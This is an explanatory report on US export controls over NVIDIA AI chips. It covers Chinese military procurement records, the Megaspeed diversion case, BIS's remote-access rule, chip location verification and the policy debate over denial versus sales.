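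Those chips may have entered China legally before the controls took effect. In a second review that April, Reuters found that ten Chinese buyers had acquired servers with restricted NVIDIA chips from 11 little-known sellers. Reuters could not determine whether the sellers were using up old stock. NVIDIA called the quantities "a negligible fraction of the products sold worldwide".

*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) contains the largest collection of military records so far. John Costello, a former US cyber official, works for WireScreen, which sells information on Chinese companies. He analysed more than 3,800 procurement records for high-end chips and computing, and traced a network of 374 organisations that included PLA units, universities, resellers and shell companies.

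According to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), Chinese military units sought NVIDIA chips in more than 500 cases, either by name or by a matching technical description. The records run from 2019 to 2025, covering periods before and after the United States restricted each chip. Nearly every branch of the PLA appears in them, including units that simulate nuclear explosions, attack computer networks and plan war games. The Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare and reconnaissance, was the largest buyer among the service branches. Some suppliers hid American chips inside servers they sold as "domestic".

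In January 2024, a cyber unit in Beijing asked for four servers with A100s that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Hashcat makes huge numbers of guesses, scrambles each the same way the stolen passwords were scrambled, and looks for a match. No guess depends on another, so the chips hardly need to communicate, and the program involves no AI. Gaming cards do this work well. The unit might have had other plans for the servers, but password cracking alone didn't require chips that any export rule was designed to withhold.

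McFaul and Bresnick describe requests with a clearer use for AI. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory sought 16 H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures with the help of two Chinese language models, the larger with 70 billion weights. The larger model takes up 140 gigabytes in FP16, which would just fit on two H100s, so 16 would leave room to adapt it or run several copies. A request from July 2025 was for a server with H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system", which might mean a weapon or something quite different. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American hardware between 2023 and 2026, but say they can't assess from their documents how much of it the PLA uses.

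In September 2026, C4ADS (2026) reported that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips, worth $1.7 million, in about six months. Fifty-six chips would fill seven ordinary AI servers. C4ADS found that suppliers often bundled the chips into much larger orders, where regulators are less likely to notice them. The report also covers shipments through Southeast Asia and the ownership of Megaspeed, a Singapore importer.

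C4ADS writes that most of these buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry, but these ties vary widely. Its examples include a telecommunications institute under the industry ministry, which bought four A100s, and Peking University's medical centre, for which it cites only "indirect ties" to the arms industry. The 56 chips are good evidence that restricted chips were reaching Chinese institutions in 2025, but rather weak evidence of how many of them did military work.

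### From request to use

In a military purchase, a unit publishes a request, suppliers bid, the unit awards a contract, the supplier delivers, and somebody installs the chips and uses them. Most of the public records come from the first three stages. WireScreen's collection shows that PLA units repeatedly sought the chips and that suppliers repeatedly agreed to deliver them on the military's terms, but it doesn't document the final delivery. Costello went a little further than this evidence supports when he told The New York Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the PLA.

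Suppliers probably kept some of those promises. Units presumably wouldn't keep publishing requests for six years if suppliers never delivered, and the academy's research papers confirm that at least some military scientists received American chips. The total is much harder to estimate. A count of requests can include the same tender twice if a unit cancels it and publishes it again, and may miss secret purchases, rented chips and chips inside finished products. C4ADS thinks its own count is almost certainly too low, which is plausible because it covers a short period and relies on documents that name the chip.

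A record is also weak evidence of whether anyone broke US law. The supplier may have imported the chips before the restriction, bought them from a Chinese company that had a licence, or got them from a smuggler. Reuters could not establish which of these happened with the two H200s at Northwestern Polytechnical University. All three are possible, because both licensed and smuggled H200s were reaching China in 2026.

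Finally, the PLA decides what to publish. If it moved its NVIDIA orders to secret channels, the number of published orders would fall while the purchases continued, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the controls had worked.

### NVIDIA's reply, and the Huawei orders

NVIDIA argues that the PLA has requested too few chips to matter. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, and that the PLA's requests fell far short of that. He called the idea that China's military relies on a small number of NVIDIA chips "silly" and said the military could rely on domestic chips, "with millions to spare".

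The comparison with 100,000 chips is the weaker part of this argument. Only developers of the largest general-purpose models need clusters of that size, while Chang Guang needed 16 chips for its satellite image models. A few thousand NVIDIA chips spread across many PLA units could support a lot of similar work, so the small total doesn't show that the military benefits little.

The point about domestic chips is stronger because so many military jobs are small. If 16 chips are enough for a job, 30 or 40 somewhat slower Chinese chips could do it too. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by The New York Times, estimated that Huawei would make millions of AI chips in 2026. The Jamestown Foundation found military contracts that went to companies whose products use Huawei's AI chips, which were a key selling point. Many of the requests that McFaul and Bresnick read require domestic technology.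 CSET had found no orders for Chinese AI chips in the 2020 records, so the PLA's buying has changed a good deal since then.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to report on the security risks of trade with China, concluded in its annual report of 18 November 2026 that the PLA was trying to evade US controls to get the most advanced chips. The commission judged that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips still trail those of NVIDIA and AMD, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). It also found that China lags in memory, chip-making tools and an equivalent to CUDA, NVIDIA's programming software, according to Stan (2026) in *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*.

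Both positions can be true. Slower chips and scarce memory seriously handicap a company training a very large model, but they matter much less to a military unit that wants two servers. CUDA could explain why such a unit still asks for NVIDIA chips, since the unit's programmers may have years of code that runs on them and would have to be adapted and retested for Huawei's. In that case, the PLA prefers American chips but doesn't depend on them, and if the supply were cut off, it would need time and effort to switch. Neither NVIDIA nor the commission has published figures that show how much time and effort.

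### Delay and compromise

WireScreen's records contain some evidence that the controls hinder the PLA. Costello told The New York Times that the controls introduce "a lot of friction" and that the PLA took about a year to adapt. It lowered some technical requirements, brought in new kinds of companies as buyers and increasingly rented computing power.

The clearest example is the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, one of the Cyberspace Force's main research institutes. After the 2022 and 2023 controls, some of its tenders for American AI hardware failed, and it had to reissue them in a different form.

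The United States put the Jiangnan Institute on the Entity List in 2019, but the institute's trouble getting chips appeared only after BIS restricted exports of the same chips to everyone in China. This suggests that the listing alone was not enough. Resellers could easily get A100s for a listed institute while Chinese civilian companies were free to import them, and found it harder once those companies were not. One institute's tenders can't prove this, and demand for AI chips was also rising everywhere in 2023, which would have made them harder to get in any case. But the explanation also fits the academy's record, since it bought through resellers while most of the chips were freely available.

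If this is right, much of the buyer rules' effect comes from limits on China's total chip supply, and the rules weaken when BIS licenses more chips for Chinese civilians. According to Stan, NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H100-generation chips in China in the third quarter of 2026, before it stopped shipping them in November. Every buyer had promised not to use the chips for military purposes. A reseller would have found it far easier to get chips from a buyer who broke that promise than from a smuggler.

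### Sixteen chips or 100,000

Assuming a price of $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion spent over three months would buy 80,000 chips. Suppose Chinese customers buy 400,000 chips in a year through 50,000 orders, each for one eight-chip server, and 100 of those orders are secretly for the PLA. Suppose sellers and officials have an excellent screening method that flags 90% of the military orders and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones.

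military orders flagged: 0.90 × 100 = 90

civilian orders flagged: 0.02 × 49,900 ≈ 1,000

About one flagged order in 12 is military, so investigators spend most of their time on innocent customers. The method also misses ten military orders totaling 80 chips, five times as many as Chang Guang used.

The buyer can also try again. If each attempt had a 90% chance of failing, 20 independent attempts would give the buyer an 88% chance of getting at least one server (1 − 0.9^20). Republishing a failed tender takes little effort, as the Jiangnan Institute's example suggests.

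A buyer that needs 100,000 chips would need about $3 billion and 140 megawatts of power. The table assumes $30,000 and 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the server and cooling.

| | Chips | Eight-chip servers | Chip cost | Power | Share of a 400,000-chip market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLA laboratory's request, May 2025 | 16 | 2 | $0.5 million | 22 kilowatts | 0.004% |
| Enough H100s to match Crossroads | 900 | 113 | $27 million | 1.3 megawatts | 0.2% |
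| Planned computing centre in Gansu | 3,072 | 384 | $92 million | 4.3 megawatts | 0.8% |
| Very large training cluster | 100,000 | 12,500 | $3 billion | 140 megawatts | 25% |

Two servers fit in a van and run in an ordinary machine room. A cluster of 100,000 chips would use a quarter of a year's supply in this example and draw four times as much power as El Capitan. Its owner would need land, a grid connection, builders and probably bank loans, so dozens of companies would learn about the project. Splitting the order among a thousand shell companies would hide the purchases, but the chips would still have to be in one place for the training run.

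Much smaller projects leave traces. Baptista (2026), in *Exclusive-Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects*, reviewed some 150 tenders, investment plans and company disclosures and found more than $3 billion worth of Chinese computing projects designed around restricted NVIDIA chips. The total includes buildings and power systems, and some of the projects may never be completed. Mint's *Nvidia processors power Chinese AI data centre projects worth $3 billion* describes several, including the Gansu centre and one in Inner Mongolia with 625 planned H200 servers, or about 5,000 chips if each server holds eight. These are mostly civilian projects whose developers advertised them to attract partners and loans. The PLA would be more discreet, though it couldn't hide the building or its electricity supply from satellites.

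Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, told Reuters in 2024 that the United States could not realistically keep every chip out of China, because chips are small and easy to smuggle. He thought the US aim was to make large clusters difficult to build. A few hundred chips in PLA laboratories are tolerable under that aim, but they matter more if the aim is to keep computing power away from weapons designers. The 900 chips that would match Crossroads are a small share of the market, and a laboratory could collect them over a few years. It could do its many smaller runs without linking all the chips together.

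Noticing a large cluster also doesn't reveal who uses it. A local firm is building the Gansu centre and could rent the chips to a hospital, a chatbot developer or a defence institute. Sunny Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, told Baptista that Washington should shift its focus from who buys the chips to "who ultimately uses the computing power".

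## Can anyone tell what a chip is used for after it is sold or rented?

Usually only the people who run a program on a chip know what the program is for. The companies that make, sell and house the chip know other details, such as its serial number, its address or who pays the bill. Even the country a chip is in can be hard to establish. US officials have spent more than two years investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA hardware, sent some of it on to China. In November 2026 the US government extended its controls from selling chips to renting them, and Congress is close to requiring location checks. These measures could help officials learn where chips are and which companies use them, but officials would still learn little about what the chips are used for.

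### What each company in the chain knows

NVIDIA sells most of its data-centre chips through other companies rather than directly to the companies that use them, as Tom's Hardware explains. A chip might go from NVIDIA to a server builder in Taiwan, then to a distributor in Singapore, and then to a data centre in Malaysia whose owner rents it by the hour to a software company. The software company may have customers of its own.

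| | Usually knows | Usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | model, serial number, direct customer | later owners, unless they report back or allow visits |
| Server builder | the buyer and the delivery address | whether the buyer resold the server |
| Data-centre operator | how many chips are running, their power use and network traffic, who pays | what the customer's program is for |
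| Cloud customer | the program and the data | sometimes, what its own customers do with the results |
| US government | licence applications, export records, what inspectors find on visits | most of what happens between visits |

The operator is in the best position to notice something odd, but it earns money from the customer and has often promised not to look at the customer's data. Recent NVIDIA chips also have a mode that shields a customer's program and data from the operator.

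### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, which grew out of a Chinese gaming company, rents out AI chips in Southeast Asia. Its customers include the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Crypto News Navigator, apparently repeating a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Malaysian and Indonesian customs records show imports of 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs between Megaspeed's launch in 2023 and November 2025. The GPUs were worth at least $4.6 billion, and more than half came from the Blackwell line. When NVIDIA staff visited Megaspeed's data centres, they saw only a few thousand Blackwells.

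On those figures, more than 60,000 Blackwells were missing from the places NVIDIA looked. The gap is too large to be a counting error, but it doesn't show where the chips went. Some could have been at other sites or still in their packaging. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that data centres often keep new computers in boxes for weeks or months, and that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let NVIDIA look at all of them.

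The official response was slow. *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* (Eastland and Diaz) reports that the US inquiry began in 2024 and that the Commerce Department asked NVIDIA for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its own no-sale list that June. At about the same time, BIS agents carried out an end-use check, in which officials try to confirm that goods are being used as the buyer promised. BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months later. Another batch of Blackwells had apparently reached Megaspeed in late 2025, after NVIDIA's ban. NVIDIA may have sold those chips before June, or an intermediary may have supplied them.

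In the listing, BIS cited a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six others were involved in diversion or would become involved, which is not a finding that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and Alibaba, whose Singapore unit is also on the list, has denied ever diverting restricted chips. NVIDIA says it has found no proof against Megaspeed, and the Justice Department is still investigating. None of these accounts connects the missing chips to a military user.

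Much of Megaspeed's known business was legal. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains that companies in Singapore could buy advanced chips for their data centres without a licence until November 2026. Sending the chips on to China without a licence would have been illegal.

Renting the chips to Chinese companies was generally allowed, but according to Holland & Knight, BIS now says an existing rule already required a licence if a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing. If Alibaba rented that much at one of Megaspeed's sites, the suppliers could have broken the rule even if no chips left Malaysia. No public evidence shows how much Alibaba rented.

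### The December hearings

A seller can inspect a data center to check that its chips are still there, but this doesn't show what they are being used for. Renting makes this harder to determine, because a customer can run programs on the chips from another country. The cloud provider can check the customer's identity and monitor how much computing it uses, but those records may not show whether a model is being trained for civilian or military use. The customer may also hide its identity behind a shell company or later give the trained model to a military.

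Jensen Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers containing NVIDIA hardware into China. He said the diversion happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. He denied that NVIDIA had knowingly diverted anything or broken export law.

A year earlier, Jensen Huang had told Bloomberg that NVIDIA had found "no diversion" to China. When Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether diversion had been going on at the time, he answered that NVIDIA's investigations then had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. In his written statement, quoted in Republic World's *'Don't Believe Megaspeed Was Diverting Chips to China'*, he says he believes NVIDIA never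 knowingly supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it thought was passing them on to China or would do so.

That statement could be true even if smuggling was widespread. But deliberately avoiding the facts can count as knowledge under US export rules, so NVIDIA's response to the warning signs matters. In NVIDIA's favour, its top lawyer, Tim Teter, stopped sales to Megaspeed after Megaspeed blocked some inspections. But Huang could not recall when he learned of that decision. Lawmakers also said that Huang had described Teter as responsible for export compliance, while Teter told them he was not.

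Other cases support Huang's concession. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. That is about half of one per cent of the sum in the Super Micro case. If the prosecutors are right, researchers working from trade records find only a tiny part of the traffic.

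Epoch AI, a research group, uses Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how much computing power has been smuggled. This means running a calculation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain numbers. Epoch draws on indictments and press investigations for evidence that chips have left the legal supply chain and that dealers have sold them inside China. This method can give a range for the total, but it can't identify who uses the chips.

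### Renting computing power

A customer who rents chips never has to import them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that no American supplier could have shipped to it. But since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply such chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever their offices are, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms.

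BIS released a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual performance scores. TechCrunch estimates that the threshold equals about 750 H100s or H200s (cited in The Vanguard USA, 2026). Fewer than 240 B300s would reach it, because each has a higher score.

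The next table compares the threshold with clusters that would do various kinds of work.

| Cluster | Aggregate TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chang Guang's 16 A800s (satellite image models) | about 80,000 | 0.7% |
| 570 AMD MI325X chips | 11.9 million | 99% |
| 900 H100s (enough to match Crossroads in FP64) | 14.2 million | 119% |
| DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s (V3 language model) | 32.4 million | 270% |

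Chang Guang's cluster would have to be 150 times larger to reach the threshold. A customer could also train a model like DeepSeek-V3 on 750 H100s, though it would take more than five months instead of two. Like other TPP limits, the threshold is a poor guide to whether a cluster is useful for weapons simulation. The 570 AMD chips in the table fall just below it, but their combined FP64 rating is about 47 petaflops, one and a half times that of Crossroads. A warhead laboratory would be very unlikely to run secret codes in a foreign company's data centre, but a university group might use one for unclassified airflow research.

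The threshold is still low by the standards of earlier policy. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which never took effect, would have exempted small orders from export licensing up to a limit more than twice as high. The new rule also counts linked data centres together if they share work as one system, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between two connected buildings. But a customer who rents 500 H100s from each of three unconnected operators would apparently stay below the threshold at all three. The customer could run hundreds of separate simulations on those chips, though training one large model would be awkward.

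### Duties for suppliers and operators

The rule makes suppliers do much of the checking. They must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether companies or people in the restricted countries own or control any of them. If the centre refuses or can't answer, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Suppliers must also warn the recipient that it will need a licence if it later rents above the threshold, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

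If a data centre operator starts providing restricted access on chips it already has, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs approval. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes this as a control that can apply long after the original export. Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Centres that American companies run abroad are not exempt.

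Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or provides models for a Chinese company, so using a middleman is not supposed to get around it. To apply the rule, an operator has to know who its customers' customers are, and Huang said NVIDIA loses track at that level.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS thinks smugglers are more likely to divert chips from those countries. Recipients with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports listing the product, quantity and final destination. Holland & Knight describe a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved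 organisations.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over cloud computing, but Congress has not passed it. The law firm WilmerHale doubts that existing law covers everything in the rule.

One exception depends on what the chips are used for. Access that serves only a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop, needs no licence if the supplier reports it to BIS. The system may only rank, filter or suggest, and must not generate new content. Applying the exception therefore requires someone to know what is running on the chips. Apart from this exception, the rule depends mainly on where companies are headquartered, so it treats a Chinese hospital and a Chinese missile contractor the same way.

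### Checking location with the speed of light

A location check uses a key inside the chip that nobody should be able to extract. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with the key and returns it, and the landmark measures the delay, which limits how far away the chip can be. The number is different each time, so an old reply cannot be reused. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne proposed a system of this type in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). Satellite navigation would be simpler but less reliable, because its signals are easy to fake and rarely reach the inside of a data centre.

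Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, or about 200 in glass fibre. Suppose an operator states that its chips are in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore, and a landmark in Singapore gets a signed reply after 5 milliseconds:

greatest possible distance = 300 × 5 ÷ 2 = 750 kilometres

Dividing by two accounts for the return trip. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is about 1,900 kilometres away, so the chip that signed the number can't be in China. Network equipment can't change this, because it can add delay but can't remove any.

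If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,500 kilometres of the landmark, an area that includes both Johor and most of China's big cities. It might be in Shenzhen, or in Johor behind a slow connection. Only a fast reply proves much about location, because the chip must then be close to the landmark. The method also works poorly near borders. Hanoi is roughly 130 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to reply to a local landmark in under a millisecond to show that it wasn't in China, and signing the number could take longer than that.

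The check fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another machine near the landmark. A chip that is switched off or cut off from the internet can't reply, so the check can't distinguish a smuggled chip in a closed network in China from an unopened one in a Malaysian warehouse. Regular checks would still have given investigators in the Megaspeed case a list of serial numbers for chips that had never replied, which a few visits could not provide.

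Electricity use is a cruder check. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. At roughly 2 kilowatts each with cooling, 60,000 Blackwells would need about 120 megawatts. If a company had imported that many and its sites drew only 10 megawatts, officials would know most of the chips were not running there.

NVIDIA confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software, which customers can choose to install, that can indicate which country a chip is in by measuring the delay of signals to the company's servers. Huang told the Senate committee in his written statement that NVIDIA had also deployed Fleet Intelligence, a technology to help detect and prevent smuggling. Optional software can help an honest operator find stolen chips, but a smuggler would not use it. No one appears to have published error rates from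 a large trial of location checks on AI chips.

Location checks can't show who is using chips that are allowed to be in China. According to Reuters, licensing data released by a House committee in November show that the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. A location check would give the same result for a chip in a Beijing office and one in a nearby PLA building. Rented chips in Malaysia would also pass, whoever was using them.

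### Seals and limits on links

Tamper-evident hardware shows whether someone has opened it. A server could have a numbered seal on its case, or a circuit board wrapped in a mesh of fine wires, where cutting the mesh erases the secret key. Nuclear inspectors use seals to confirm that nobody has opened a container since their last visit. On an AI server, an intact seal is evidence that the parts are still the ones the maker installed, including the part that signs location checks. A seal doesn't record what the server has computed, and an inspector has to be allowed into the room to check a physical one.

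Limiting the links between chips would restrict what a buyer can build. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, discuss one such design, the "fixed set", in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). Each chip would exchange data at high speed only with a set group of partners. If each group had 64 chips, a training run that took DeepSeek's 2,048 chips two months would take more than five years on one group. DeepSeek's engineers coped with the slower links of the A800 and H800, which were a milder limit, but a fixed set would be much harder to work around.

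The limit would also still allow a good deal of military work. Sixteen chips are enough for a satellite image model, and password cracking needs almost no communication between chips. Sixty-four H100s have a rated FP64 speed of about 2.2 petaflops, so a weapons laboratory could run a long series of medium-sized simulations on several separate groups of this size, though not one giant simulation. Civilian companies that train large models would need chips without the limit, and someone would have to decide which companies to trust with them.

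### Recognising a program from outside

An operator can learn a lot about a program without reading its code. NVIDIA's monitoring software reports how much of the time a chip's FP64 units, matrix units, memory and links are busy, and different kinds of work tend to produce different patterns of use.

| Typical pattern | Arithmetic | Traffic between chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a large language model | low-precision matrix units busy | heavy in every cycle, across the whole cluster | high, with all chips rising and falling together |
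| Answering users' questions | matrix units busy in bursts | mostly within small groups | follows the number of users |
| Simulating airflow | FP64 units and memory busy | mostly between chips with neighbouring cells | fairly steady |

To build a classifier, engineers record these signals while known programs run, train a model to match each pattern to its program, and test it on recordings left out of training. Bogdan Copos and Sean Peisert did something similar using only power readings in *Catch Me If You Can* (2020). They measured the power use of a rack of computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory while it ran scientific benchmarks, and identified programs with precision and recall of up to 95%. Precision is the share of identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of a program's runs that the system identifies.

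That is impressive for such a simple signal, but the test was easier than monitoring customers on a cloud service. The researchers knew which programs to look for, and nobody was trying to hide them. A customer who wanted to avoid notice could slow a program down, add pointless calculations or run two jobs at once. This takes extra computing time, so it is least attractive for very large training runs, where a few per cent more work is expensive.

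New methods also make these patterns less distinct. A laboratory that used the Ozaki scheme to run FP64 matrix products on a B300 would keep its low-precision matrix units busy, much as AI training does. A physicist who trains a surrogate model on simulation results is training a neural network, even if the network predicts explosions. Recommender systems have traditionally spent much of their time looking up entries in very large tables, which would help an operator check the exception in the November rule. Some newer ones use the same basic design as language models and would be harder to distinguish from them.

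### One program, two purposes

Even with a perfect classifier, a cloud operator who learned that a customer was simulating air at five times the speed of sound could not tell from this whether the customer was designing a missile or a capsule that returns astronauts to Earth. Both jobs might run the same code on a grid of similar size, so their power use, memory traffic and use of links would be practically identical.

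An operator couldn't identify the use by reading the code either, because the difference is in the input file that describes the vehicle's shape. The operator would need access to that file and an engineer who could interpret it. Even then, some shapes would be ambiguous, because early studies often use simple cones and plates.

The purpose of an image model is even harder to determine, because it may not have been decided when the model is trained. Months later and in another building, someone could use a few chips and a much shorter training run to teach Chang Guang's crane-finding model to find aircraft. An inspector who watched all 150 days of the original training would have seen a company training a model to recognise patterns in satellite pictures, as a crop insurer might.

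An operator can judge purpose better from ordinary business information, such as who the customer is, who owns it and what it sells, than from technical monitoring. That means the operator still has to identify military buyers. Monitoring could help by revealing activity that contradicts what a customer has said. If a customer says it runs a recommender system but its chips behave for weeks as if they were training a large language model, the operator has good reason to ask questions.

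### Privacy, security and sales

Privacy objections are stronger the more a check reveals. A location check that gives only the country reveals little more than a shipping label does. Constant monitoring of power and memory reveals more, since a rival could use the readings to work out when a company was training a new model and roughly how large it was. Supporters of monitoring point out that operators already collect these readings to bill customers and repair machines. Customers agreed to those uses, but requiring operators to send the readings to a foreign government would be a new one. An operator could instead tell BIS only whether a customer had passed a threshold, but BIS would then have to trust the operator.

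NVIDIA has objected mainly on security grounds. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips do not have kill switches or backdoors, and should not, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. This is a strong argument against a remote off switch, since an attacker who took control of one could shut down computers at hospitals and banks all at once. The argument is weaker against location checks, which only need the chip to sign a number and give the landmark no control over the chip. Location checks would still add software that an attacker could search for flaws.

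Tracking could also hurt sales. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the H20, after US lawmakers had called for tracking in chips. Buyers in other countries may also dislike American tracking and turn to other suppliers. For now, though, the best alternatives mostly come from American companies too, and a law that covered all of them would not put NVIDIA at a disadvantage against AMD. The risk of losing sales to Huawei is greater, especially among customers who don't need the fastest chips.

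### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days after the bill became law to require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. It required "feasible and appropriate" techniques but did not specify which. Companies would have to report signs of diversion, and the department would study further safeguards. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. NVIDIA has opposed mandatory location checks and diversion reports.

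The bill is not yet law. On 3 December 2026, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill along with two other measures on chip exports. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Scott was the last congressional leader whose approval the sponsors needed, and that the text had changed very little. Both houses still have to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century, and the president has to sign it. The original wording applies to chips before they are exported, so it would not by itself require location checks on the 136,000 GPUs that Megaspeed had already imported.

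## Do chip controls slow military programmes, and what do they cost?

US controls have left China with far less AI computing power than it could otherwise buy, but no public evidence shows that they have delayed a particular weapon. Most of the harm falls on civilians, who would have used most of the chips. People who accept both points still disagree about policy, largely because they have different expectations of how Chinese chipmakers will respond when American chips stop arriving.

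### Deny the chips, or sell older ones

Supporters of broad denial argue that if a seller can't tell a missile laboratory from a translation company, the only reliable way to keep chips from the laboratory is to withhold them from both. Gregory Allen, who helped develop AI weapons at the US Defense Department and now runs an analysis firm, made the military case in NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026). He said that billions of dollars' worth of advanced NVIDIA chips had reached China, that military AI research organisations had some of them, and that the US and Chinese governments both see the technology as "foundational to the future of military superiority".

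The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission thinks denying China chips has worked so far. Its 2026 report calls China's shortage of computing power substantial and "largely due to U.S. export controls", according to Stan. The Biden administration went furthest with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it.

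In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire (2025), a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes an economic argument against selling computing power to China. He thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, applications and electricity, which leaves computing power as the one large American advantage.

In December 2025, President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell China the H200, its best chip before the Blackwell generation, with the US government collecting 25%. He said the sales would keep American firms ahead by cutting demand for Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). On this reasoning, companies that can buy H200s would buy fewer chips from Huawei, which would then have less money for research and fewer programmers writing software for its products. China would stay dependent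 on hardware that Washington could later cut off. The administration also argues that the chips are generations behind the latest technology, as Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports.

The policy leaves little room for error, because a chip has to be better than Huawei's to win over its customers, but one that is much better gives Chinese developers, and potentially the PLA, something they can't get at home. Senator Elizabeth Warren thinks the H200 is much too capable to sell to China and said the sales risked "turbo-charging" the country's bid for military dominance.

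Others think controls mainly push Chinese companies to build substitutes. A former congressman argues this in a Townhall opinion article, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets, he voted for a law that put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then developed satellites without American parts and advertised them as "ITAR-free", after the initials of the US arms export rules. He now believes the law undermined the American satellite industry.

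The satellite precedent gives good reason to think that chip controls could drive away customers in friendly countries. It is less useful for predicting what Chinese chipmakers can do, because the United States and its allies also restrict the machines that make advanced chips.

### The 2015 listing and Sunway TaihuLight

A closer precedent dates from February 2015, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and three national supercomputing centres to its export blacklist in *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015). NUDT had used American processors to build the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers, which BIS wrote were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". Suppliers then needed a licence to send the four organisations anything covered by US export rules.

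Sixteen months later, a new Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the world ranking. It ran on Chinese processors and reached 93 petaflops on the Linpack benchmark, nearly three times the speed of Tianhe-2.

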